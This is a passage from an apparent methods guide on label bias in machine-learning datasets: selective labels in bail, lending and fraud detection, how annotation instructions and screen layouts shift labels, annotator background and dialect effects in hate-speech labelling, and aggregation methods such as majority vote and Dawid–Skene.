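Fogliato and colleagues stress that correcting the label also requires knowing how often people offend. If each offence has the same independent chance q of leading to an arrest, a person who commits n offences has a chance of at least one arrest of

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Based on each city's arrest rate, someone who commits one assault has a 26% chance of arrest in Memphis and a 54% chance in Nashville. For someone who commits five, the chances are 78% and 98%. The size of the label error therefore depends on how many offences each person commits, which we can't count from the FBI data because they have no offender identifiers.

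Adding features won't necessarily help. A model that includes the city as a feature would predict fewer new arrests in Memphis, which may be right for arrests but wrong for offences. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the common view that such models should use all the available data. A narrower target may be more useful. Because few rapes lead to an arrest, a model that predicts any violent arrest can underestimate the risk from sex offenders. Fogliato and colleagues recommend that developers either account for this or predict only the type of crime that concerns them.

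### Outcomes that an earlier decision hides

Whether a defendant would return to court becomes known only if the judge grants bail, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses this example. Similarly, a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

Judges may also base their decisions on things the dataset leaves out, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 defendants with identical records, and 22 in each group would miss their court date if released. Judges release 60 from A and 30 from B, and a tenth of the people they release miss their court date. A developer then has to decide what to do about the defendants who weren't released.

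| Treatment of detained defendants | Estimated rate in A | Estimated rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10% | 10% |
| Label them as returning | 6% | 3% |
| Label them as failing to return | 46% | 73% |
| True rate | 22% | 22% |

Selective labels can cause either sampling bias or label bias. Leaving out the detained defendants makes the sample unrepresentative, while filling in their labels makes two identical groups look different.

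An unrepresentative sample is commonly corrected by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such corrections often fail when outcomes are recorded only for some people, even if the dataset contains everything the decision-makers saw. For example, if judges detain everyone with a certain criminal record, the sample of released defendants includes nobody with that record to give more weight to. The paper proposes using the experts' decisions as additional labels where the experts are consistent. This assumes that they agree because they are right, but a shared prejudice would produce the same agreement.

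### Three ways to learn about the missing outcomes

The first approach uses differences in leniency between decision makers, which can be large. Emily Leslie, an economist at Brigham Young University, cites a 1932 study of judges in New Jersey who received their cases at random. The harshest imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method uses differences in leniency between human judges to compare a model with them. Say a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, 14 of whom fail to return, and a strict judge releases 60 of 100, 9 of whom fail to return. The model ranks the 80 defendants the lenient judge released by risk and removes the 20 riskiest. If 6 of the remaining 60 failed to return, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The main assumption is that the judges received similar cases,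 as they would if a court assigned cases at random. The method also assumes the model would have detained the 20 people the lenient judge detained, and in this example it can't test a release rate above 80%.

The same numbers also give an estimated failure rate for borderline defendants. The lenient judge released 20 more people and had 5 more failures, which suggests a rate of 25% among those additional people. This estimate further assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, and that the judges affect whether people return only through the release decision. The second assumption would fail if, for example, one judge also arranged reminders about court dates.

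Bounds need fewer assumptions but give less precise answers. If a share s of a group has a recorded outcome, and the rate among them is p, then

s × p ≤ true rate ≤ s × p + (1 − s)

The lower bound is the rate if none of the missing cases are positive, and the upper bound is the rate if all of them are. These bounds require only that the recorded outcomes be correct. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, and 10% of borrowers in each group default. The true default rate among all applicants is between 8% and 28% for A and between 5% and 55% for B, so the lender can't tell which group is riskier. Assuming that refused applicants would default between one and three times as often as borrowers narrows the bounds to 10% to 14% for A and 10% to 20% for B, but these bounds may be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

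The most direct approach is to approve some of the refused cases at random. If the lender refused 1,000 people from B, it could pick 50 of them by lottery and lend to them on normal terms. If 15 default, the estimated default rate among the refused is 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. If the lender also approved 1,000 people from B, and they default at 10%, the estimated rate for B as a whole is about 20%, give or take 6 points. These estimates are valid only if the lottery is random and getting a loan this way doesn't change how people repay.

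Random approval relies least on guesswork, but the lender would lose money on 15 loans and might leave those borrowers in debt. A court that released defendants by lottery could put the public at risk, so courts will usually have to rely on differences in leniency or on bounds. Researchers are still improving the methods for such cases. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that clarifies existing rules of thumb and offers more rigorous ways to estimate how well an AI system would perform when the data come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

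### A model that creates its own labels

Once a model is in use, its decisions can determine which outcomes appear in the next dataset. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, studied this with more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a large bank, about 1% of which were fraudulent. When a model blocks an application, the bank never learns whether it was fraudulent. Yet it is common to label blocked applications as fraud and train the next model on them.

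Labeling every blocked application as fraud is risky because fraud is rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that wrongly blocks 5% of the 99,000 honest ones would add 4,950 false fraud labels. The 1,000 fraudulent applications would also be labeled as fraud, either because the model blocks them or because the fraud is discovered later. Of the 5,950 fraud labels, 83% would therefore belong to honest applicants.

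The error then grows because the bank uses these labels to set the next model's threshold. The bank aims to block 5% of the applicants labeled "honest", which no longer include the 4,950. If the next model blocks those 4,950 as well as 5% of the remaining honest applicants, its real false positive rate is nearly 10%, although the bank believes it is 5%.

Pombal and colleagues simulated the process with past applications, treating the original labels as true. They trained a model, used its decisions to create labels, moved forward a month and repeated this until they had trained four models. For older applicants, the real false positive rate rose from 8% to 30%. The gap between older and younger applicants also widened, which the bank would not have seen in its own data.

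The researchers then set a separate threshold for each age group so that both appeared to have the same false positive rate. The real gap still tended to widen as wrong labels accumulated. Discarding older training data seemed to bring the apparent error rate closer to the real one but widened the gap between the age groups. They conclude that banks should deal with the selective labels before trying to make such a model fair.

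A bank can start by storing "blocked by the model" separately from "confirmed fraud", so that the model's guesses are never labeled as confirmed fraud in the next training set. It can also let a small random share of the flagged applications through and track the outcomes. Giving those accounts a low credit limit would reduce the losses, but it might also change how fraudsters use them, which would make the outcomes less representative of ordinary accounts.

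## Writing the instructions and designing the labelling task

Labelling a post as offensive, unlike recording whether a borrower defaulted, requires asking an annotator, and the answer depends partly on how the question is asked. Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) note in *Annotation Sensitivity* that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to changes in wording than questions about facts.

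The usual quality checks can miss these effects. If all annotators use the same annotation instrument, it influences every label, so comparing annotators with each other won't reveal the effect. They may agree closely on labels that would have been different with another set of questions.

### Asking about facts or about a rule

Suppose a school wants a model that recognises outfits that break its dress code. It could ask annotators whether each outfit breaks the code. Or it could ask only factual questions, which seem more objective, such as whether the skirt is short, and work out the violations itself. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two methods give different results, although in principle they should give the same one.

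The researchers wrote a fictional rule for each of four domains. Each rule listed three features, and an item with any one of them violated the rule.

| Items | Rule | Features that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of outfits | Office or school dress code | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Photos of meals | School meal policy | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
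| Photos of dogs | Pet code for an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Online comments | Forum guidelines | Negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language |

Each domain had 2,000 items. In the "descriptive" condition, participants said whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a participant said yes to any feature. In the "normative" condition, participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition, and nobody took part in more than one condition for the same domain. The researchers recruited 3,373 participants from the US and Canada through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

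Participants found more violations when they were only describing. The average share of people whose answers made an item a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the descriptive condition for meals and dogs, but less than 8 points higher for outfits and comments. Labels differed significantly between the two conditions for 37.8% of meals but only 3.5% of comments. Among meals with substantial disagreement among the descriptive labels, the share was 63%.

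Combining three answers may explain part of the gap, since each question is another chance to say yes by mistake. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false yes, 14% of harmless items would count as violations. But this can't explain all of the gap, because 11 of the 12 individual features also got more yes answers in the descriptive condition.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations. They told a third group of participants the purpose of the factual questions, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, and this group's labels still differed from the normative ones. It made no significant difference whether they asked if an item broke the rule or complied with it, or whether participants gave their verdict before or after marking the features. The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation because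 a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, could harm someone.

They then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them against normative labels. In all four domains, the models that learned from descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The loss of accuracy was comparable to the loss from adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the descriptive labels and switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.1%.

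People call a skirt short more readily than they say it breaks the dress code, so a model trained on descriptions will be too strict when it is used to judge violations. Testing it on more descriptions would not reveal the problem. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore recommend at least testing a model on normative labels collected for its actual use.

The gap would probably be smaller in a random sample, because the researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present. They also leave open whether people should judge ambiguous cases by settling the facts first or by reaching a verdict and then justifying it. A model meant to reproduce people's verdicts still needs to be trained on verdicts.

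### Definitions and worked examples

Mentioning a standard in the question does little if annotators don't know what it requires. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

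| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Without the detailed guidelines, annotators seem to have fallen back on their own opinions, whichever question they were asked. Röttger and colleagues recommend that a team decide in advance whether to survey people's opinions or apply one standard. A social media company that enforces a policy needs one standard. High agreement shows that annotators understood the standard, but the standard itself may still be bad. If the guidelines treat a word as hateful even when members of a group use it affectionately among themselves, annotators who follow them carefully will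 all mislabel those uses as hateful.

The definition can also affect how much annotators' backgrounds influence their labels. Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, asked 1,013 Americans to find arguments among 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage, using one of four guidelines. Under three of the guidelines, men and women labelled significantly different shares of sentences as arguments, and so did liberals and conservatives. Under the fourth, neither difference was significant, but agreement on individual sentences was still low. Similar overall rates therefore don't mean groups of annotators interpret the sentences the same way.

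Annotators sometimes copy patterns from the worked examples that the team did not mean them to copy. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language datasets for which crowd workers had written the items, mostly questions. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed the same pattern, as did about 60% of the items workers wrote. In one dataset about how long events last, every example used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the collected questions. When the researchers collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing workers any examples, the patterns were much less common.

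The copied patterns also made models look better than they were. The smaller models in the study scored about 7% lower on test items that didn't follow the pattern, even after training on the full dataset. For larger models the drop was about 3%. A single word in the guidelines can also have an effect. *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues* describes a dataset of conversations about people's preferences, collected using guidelines that contained the word "like". A model trained on it did 5.3 percentage points worse when a synonymous phrase replaced that word.

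These studies concern people who write text, so they are only indirect evidence about people who label it. But annotators can also learn a labelling standard from examples. In Kern and colleagues' tutorial, a cheerful tweet about finding an apartment counts as offensive because it contains a swear word. An annotator who follows this example will probably mark other friendly swearing as offensive, which would affect some groups of speakers more than others.

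Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each annotator a different random sample from a varied pool of examples. Simply adding examples may not help, since some of the datasets with the most examples also had the most copying. For a labelling task, the pool should include both harmless and violating items from every group, so that annotators don't learn to associate a group with one answer.

### Answer options and screens

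The answer options determine what annotators can record. Kern and colleagues used tweets from an earlier dataset whose annotators had to choose between hate speech, offensive language and neither. An annotator who thought a tweet was both hateful and offensive could record only one. If hateful tweets about one group were also more often offensive, the recorded rate of offensive tweets about that group would be too low.

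Kern and colleagues tested five layouts of a labelling task in which annotators could choose both labels for a tweet. They randomly assigned 917 people in the US to one layout each. Everyone saw the same definitions and examples, and three people labelled each of the 3,000 tweets in every layout.

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
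| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of each kind. Annotators may have saved effort by ticking one box when two applied, or seeing the options together may have made them think too hard about the distinction. The hate speech button also came first, and the researchers regret not testing a version with the buttons reversed.

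A team can't correct for the layout by adding a fixed number of percentage points. In an earlier study that Kern and colleagues cite, 40.0% of labels were "offensive" with a single screen, compared with 35.4% or 33.8% with separate screens, depending on the order of the questions.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the five layouts in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* and found that the estimated rates had a standard deviation between layouts of 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. Including this variation makes their variance 13 to 15 times as large as it is from sampling error alone, and the margin of error almost four times as wide. Layout affects a language model's labels differently, so a pilot with people can't replace a test of the model.

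To see whether the layout affected trained models, Kern and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on the labels from each layout. They used a test set that combined all five layouts and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positives and negatives that a model gets right. For offensive language, training on the single-screen labels gave 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the other layouts. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

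These differences were modest, but the models disagreed more about individual tweets. When predicting offensive language, the single-screen model agreed with the other models at 0.68 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The other models agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90. The models' scores also depended on which layout supplied the test labels. The researchers couldn't say which layout was best because they didn't have a correct answer for each tweet.

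### The order of the items

When annotators went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they applied a label less often if it came second. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when that task came first and 54.4% when it came second. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue but did not test for it.

Annotators may also compare each item with the ones just before it. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who, after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they might have received after more objective texts. This is one person's impression, but the paper also cites order effects in the labelling of emotions, product reviews and hate speech.

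Annotators' standards can also change from day to day. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, two annotators marked which examples they found annoying. One annotator's rate for papers from 2026 was 5.6% in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. If each batch had contained a different group's writing, this change could have looked like a difference between the groups.

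The study avoided that problem by showing the items in random order, so a change in standards affected all categories about equally. It also included 80 hidden repeats for each annotator. One annotator gave the same label both times to 61 of them, and the other to 67. Repeats take little extra work and can be used to estimate how much of the disagreement in a dataset comes from individual annotators' inconsistency.

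Random order keeps order effects from correlating with group membership, though it doesn't remove them. The team should also mix the groups within each session and avoid adding all of one group's items at the end.

### How much context to show

A remark such as "Well done" can be praise or sarcasm, and an annotator may need the rest of the conversation to tell which. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) compares emotion labels for the same remarks shown in their original order and in random order. It also considers the effect of giving annotators more context than the model. The labels may then be closer to what the speaker meant, but a model given only the remark can't learn distinctions that depend on the conversation.

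If the purpose is to find out what speakers meant, it seems better to show annotators the context and, where possible, give it to the model too. Hiding the context from annotators would make the task easier for the model but the labels less accurate. This could do more harm to groups whose language the annotators don't know well, because the annotators would have to guess more often.

Context can also include the reason for the task or the annotator's own experiences. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), annotators in a condition designed to draw on lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 in the control condition. The size of the effect varied with the subject of the items. If those subjects concern different groups of people, the prompt could raise ratings more for items about some groups than for items about others.

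### When an instrument effect is label bias

An instrument effect is label bias in the strict sense only if it makes the error rates differ between groups. Suppose groups A and B each write 100 harmless posts, of which 20 are borderline, and a factual question leads annotators to flag half of each group's borderline posts. Then ε⁻, the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, is 10% in both groups. The model will be too strict, but the labels don't favour either group.

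Now suppose 20 of A's harmless posts are borderline but only 5 of B's, perhaps because A's members tease each other more roughly. The same question then gives an ε⁻ of 10% for A and 2.5% for B. This is label bias, even though the annotators applied the same standard to every post. The two kinds of question gave different results most often for contested items, so a team should check whether one group has more of these items.

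In what they call a preliminary analysis of real comments, Balagopalan and colleagues found that a model trained on descriptive labels predicted more violations than one trained on normative labels. The difference was 13.5 percentage points for comments that mentioned men and 14.6 for those that mentioned women, so the effect in this case was close to a uniform shift.

Reiter and colleagues note that when every item goes through the same instrument, comparisons between groups may be safer than overall rates, but only if the instrument affects each group equally. An effect that differs between groups can also be useful. Röttger and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues in which targeted prompts reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels.

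### A pilot with two designs

A team can look for these effects before paying for the full dataset. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two defensible designs on the same items. Their advice is for language models, but it also works for human annotators:

1. Write down what the label should mean, then prepare two designs that a reasonable person could defend. Change one thing at a time, such as the question or the number of screens, to make the cause of any difference clear.
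2. Draw a random sample of items from each group, large enough to include borderline cases.
3. Randomly assign annotators to a design. Either split each group's items at random between the designs or, for a more precise comparison, have different annotators label every item in both.
4. Run the designs over the same days, with the items in random order and some hidden repeats.
5. Calculate the share of positive labels for each group in each design, and compare how much the share changes.

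For example, a platform takes 800 posts from each group and sends half to each design, with one label per post.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| "Does this post break the rule?" | 20% | 20% |
| "Does this post contain an insult?" | 26% | 38% |
| Change | 6 points | 18 points |

The change is 12 points larger for B. Its margin of error is

1.96 × √(sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four cells)

where p is the share of positive labels in a cell and n is the number of posts. With 400 posts per cell this comes to about 8 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With 100 per cell it would be about 17 points, and the pilot would be inconclusive. The real margin is wider if each annotator labels many posts, because those labels aren't independent.

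A larger change in one group is a reason to look closer, not proof of label bias. Suppose half of group A's posts and a tenth of group B's break the rule. A design that wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts in both groups will raise the share of positive labels by 5 points for A and 9 for B, because more of B's posts are harmless. The team should therefore read the posts whose labels changed and ask someone who knows both the policy and how the group speaks to judge which labels are right. Two designs can also share a fault, so similar results don't show that either is unbiased.

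If the pilot shows that the designs produce different labels but not which design is better, the team can use several designs in the full dataset, as Kern and colleagues suggest. It should assign the designs at random within each group, because otherwise one group might get more of its labels from a stricter design. It should also record which design produced each label.

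## Choosing annotators and combining their judgements

Two people can read the same instructions and still label an item differently, so a team has to decide who should label each item and what to record when the labels conflict. Teams commonly ask three or five people and keep the majority's answer. This works well against careless slips, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of the annotators make.

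### Dialect and offensive-language labels

Much of the early evidence that annotators share mistakes concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own rules, common among Black Americans. Some of its everyday words look like insults to outsiders. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, labelled by crowd workers. A program estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. Annotators had marked tweets with higher estimates "offensive" more often in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" more often in the larger one (0.35).

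These correlations alone don't prove label bias. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, and that search may have picked up different kinds of tweets in each dialect.

A model trained on the smaller collection flagged 46% of the tweets in African American English that annotators had considered inoffensive, compared with 9% in the English typical of white users. Yet it was more accurate on African American English, at 94% against 88%. Annotators had presumably marked most of the African American English tweets offensive, so a model that flagged nearly all of them usually matched the labels. An audit that compared only accuracy would have missed the higher rate of wrongly flagged tweets. On tweets from people who had reported their own race, the average probability the model assigned to "offensive" was 20% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors.

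Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is better evidence because the tweets stayed the same and only the information about them changed. For each of 1,351 tweets, they collected five answers to each question under each of three conditions, with different annotators in each condition. The table shows how often annotators answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| What annotators knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
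|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet's dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the text-only condition were significant except the effect of dialect on "offends me". So some of the original "offensive" labels probably came from annotators who didn't recognise the dialect. But the experiment doesn't establish how many of the tweets really were offensive. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have avoided the "yes" button so as not to seem prejudiced.

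More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 language models rated texts in African American English as more toxic than texts in standard American English.

### The role of annotators' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied why annotators differ. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African American English and five with swear words. Participants also answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes. One scale measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

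The higher people scored on the racist beliefs scale, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57. For posts in African American English, the correlation was in the opposite direction but only 0.09. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation between people's average ratings that is associated with their beliefs, which is about a third for the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the dialect posts.

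Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which also contained swearing. Conservatives rated the dialect posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, but the link between annotators' racist beliefs and their offensiveness ratings fell just short of significance. The evidence that annotators' beliefs affect their labels is therefore much weaker for dialect posts than for anti-Black posts.

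If these results hold more widely, recruiting more Black annotators would not be enough to correct the dialect labels. Sap and colleagues suggest including people who speak the dialect, or who at least know that its typical words are not toxic in themselves. Annotators' beliefs also matter, because someone with strong racist beliefs may miss attacks on Black people and, to a lesser extent, flag harmless posts by Black authors. Both errors harm the same group, but they may cancel out in the total number of posts the annotator flags.

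### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups have reclaimed slurs that others used against them, and their members use the words with pride or affection. Members seem the natural people to label posts containing these slurs. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether members agree with one another. They recruited 21 people through organisations for Black, queer and women AI researchers, and had each label 100 posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. For each post, annotators said whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech if the author belonged to the community, and whether it should if the author did not.

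The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.17 and 0.20 for each slur when they imagined an author from the community. When they imagined an outside author, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.25. Two annotators gave opposite answers about the context of one joke because one thought it referred to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

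These numbers are very uncertain because they come from so few people, all connected to AI research, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that the results apply more widely. They also gave the annotators no training. Detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement in the study by Röttger and colleagues, so some of the disagreement here may come from the lack of a shared standard. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat one or two members of a community as its spokespeople.

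The task is difficult partly because the answer depends on who wrote the post, which annotators often can't see. Perspective API, a widely used tool from Google's parent company that scores text for toxicity, also lacks this information. For the slur against Black people, its scores were closer to annotators' judgements about authors who weren't Black. They differed from the share of annotators who would report a post by an average of 0.14 for those authors and 0.42 for Black authors. For the slur against women, though, the scores were slightly closer to the judgements about authors who were women.

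### How much annotators' backgrounds explain

Some studies find clear differences between annotators from different backgrounds, while others find that background barely helps to predict an individual's judgements. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for these seemingly contradictory findings, based on three datasets of offensiveness ratings with an average of 9 to 81 annotators per item.

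No single trait, such as gender, age or country, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in the labels people gave to the same item. Pairs of annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time overall, and pairs from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups.

These numbers can be small even when groups differ a lot. Suppose 15% of group A and 30% of group B find a certain kind of post offensive, so that B's members are twice as likely to object. With equal numbers from each group, group membership explains only about 3% of the variation in labels. Two people from the same group agree 66% of the time on average, compared with 64% for two people from different groups.

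Wang and colleagues describe each label as a sum:

label = average judgement of the item + group's deviation + individual remainder

If the individual remainders are independent and have variance σ², their average over n people has variance σ²/n. Averaging doesn't shrink the group's deviation. In the example, one person's label has a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points around the group's rate, which hides a difference of 15 points. The average of 100 people's labels has a standard deviation of only about 4 points, so the difference is easy to see.

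Majority voting can also magnify the difference. If three independent annotators from A label each post, the majority will mark about 6% of these posts offensive, compared with 22% if all three come from B. Averaging the judgements shows the difference between the groups, but with majority voting some posts get a different label depending on which group annotates them.

The researchers also gave nine language models information about annotators' backgrounds and had them reason about it. The models' balanced accuracy in predicting individual labels hardly changed, rising from 58.7% to 58.8%, but the correlation between their predicted averages and the real averages for each item rose from 0.43 to 0.54. Some of this gain may have little to do with group differences. Without background information, the models predicted that almost nobody would object to 37% of the items, when this was true of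 only 17%. Mentioning the annotator's background lowered the 37% to about 26%, perhaps because it implied that people disagree.

### Recruiting a varied pool

In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn against assuming that individuals think as their group does on average. They also note that annotators' backgrounds matter more for some tasks than others. Background doesn't consistently explain disagreement about whether two words have similar meanings, and one study found that moral values affected judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) found that background improves predictions of hate speech labels only under certain conditions, such as when there is enough training data and the groups of annotators in the training and test sets are similar.

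A team should recruit for the knowledge the task requires, such as familiarity with a dialect, and not rely on demographic quotas alone. Quotas still help prevent one kind of person from labelling everything. In the second study by Sap and colleagues, two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. In their first study, the annotator pool was 13% Black. If a team drew three annotators at random from such a pool for each post, about two-thirds of the posts would have no Black annotator.

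The pool also needs to be large enough that a few people don't determine the labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 34 people labelled an average of about 88 posts each about the 2024 US election. Only two were under 35, so a researcher couldn't distinguish the views of young people from the habits of those two.

### Separating the sources of disagreement

Before deciding what to do about disagreement, a team needs to know where it comes from. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew and colleagues separate four sources. The label that person i gives to item j on occasion t is

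Yᵢⱼₜ = f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

where μⱼ is the meaning people share and δᵢⱼ is this person's own interpretation of the item. The other terms describe how reliably people express what they think: βⱼ is the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the annotator's stable tendency and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise. The table gives an example of each source from a task about offensive remarks.

| Source | Example | What a team can do |
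|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | "Oh, that's just perfect" might be sarcastic | Add context, clarify the guidelines |
| Stable tendency | One annotator regularly misses sarcasm | Hold practice rounds, correct for it statistically |
| Momentary noise | A tired annotator misreads a remark | Shorten sessions, add breaks |
| Differing interpretation | Annotators disagree whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive | Choose one standard, or keep both answers |

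Chew and colleagues tested the model with 500 items from natural language inference, a task in which annotators say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four people each labelled every item and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense.

The researchers first assumed that each item had one correct label, the one that received the most approval in the second round, and counted any other label as an error. They then estimated how much the chance of error varied, using the log-odds scale of logistic regression. The standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between occasions. A typical label had an 18% chance of being wrong. That chance rose to about 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, and to 23% for an annotator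 one standard deviation more prone to error than average.

Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of error, but this result is partly circular because an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so disagreement was part of the definition. The estimate of momentary noise is also weak because no annotator labelled an item twice. The two "occasions" were two ways of deciding whether the same label was an error.

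Chew and colleagues then counted a label as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it. This reversed the pattern, with annotators varying widely (1.19) and items hardly at all (0.05). People were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items. Each person seems to have interpreted these items consistently, even when others disagreed.

### Testing for one shared truth

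The researchers also proposed a test of whether a task has one shared truth. It uses the second round, in which everyone judged everyone's labels, and models the chance that a judge accepts a label:

log-odds of acceptance = constant + labeller + judge + item + labeller–judge pair

If agreement between annotators depends mostly on the item, they probably share one idea of the right answer and find some items hard. If it depends mostly on particular annotators, or on pairs who consistently accept each other's reasoning, there may be several valid interpretations.

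The standard deviations were 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for pairs and 0.13 for labellers. These figures seem to give only mixed support to Chew and colleagues' conclusion that individual truths describe the task better than a single one. Items varied almost as much as judges did, and twice as much as pairs. Judges may differ widely only because some are stricter, rather than because they interpret the sentences differently. Two people may also agree because they share a bad habit, such as paying too much attention to words that appear in both sentences. With only four annotators, all these estimates are rough, and the researchers call the test "evidence toward, not a proof of" human label variation.

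The test is still useful for a team that can run a second round. Even without one, the team can compare how much labels vary between items and between annotators, as long as several people label each item.

### Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene method

If the team decides that each item has one right answer, it has to combine the labels. A majority vote counts them equally. Suppose three annotators each make mistakes on 20% of posts, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or all three do:

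3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The vote cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. With five annotators it falls to 5.8%.

But annotators are rarely equally good, and they may make different kinds of mistakes. One may flag too much and another too little. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. For yes-or-no labels it works as follows:

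1. Make a first guess at each post's label, for example from the share of annotators who flagged it.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth and estimate the share of violating posts overall. For each annotator, also estimate how often they flag violating posts and how often they flag harmless ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each post is violating.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

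The third step multiplies the overall share of violating posts by the chance that each annotator would have voted as they did if the post were violating. It does the same for "harmless" and compares the two results. Say 30% of posts break the rule. Ana flags 90% of violating posts, while Ben and Carla each flag only half of them. All three flag 5% of harmless posts. If only Ana flags a post, the two products are

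violating: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.068

harmless: 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.032

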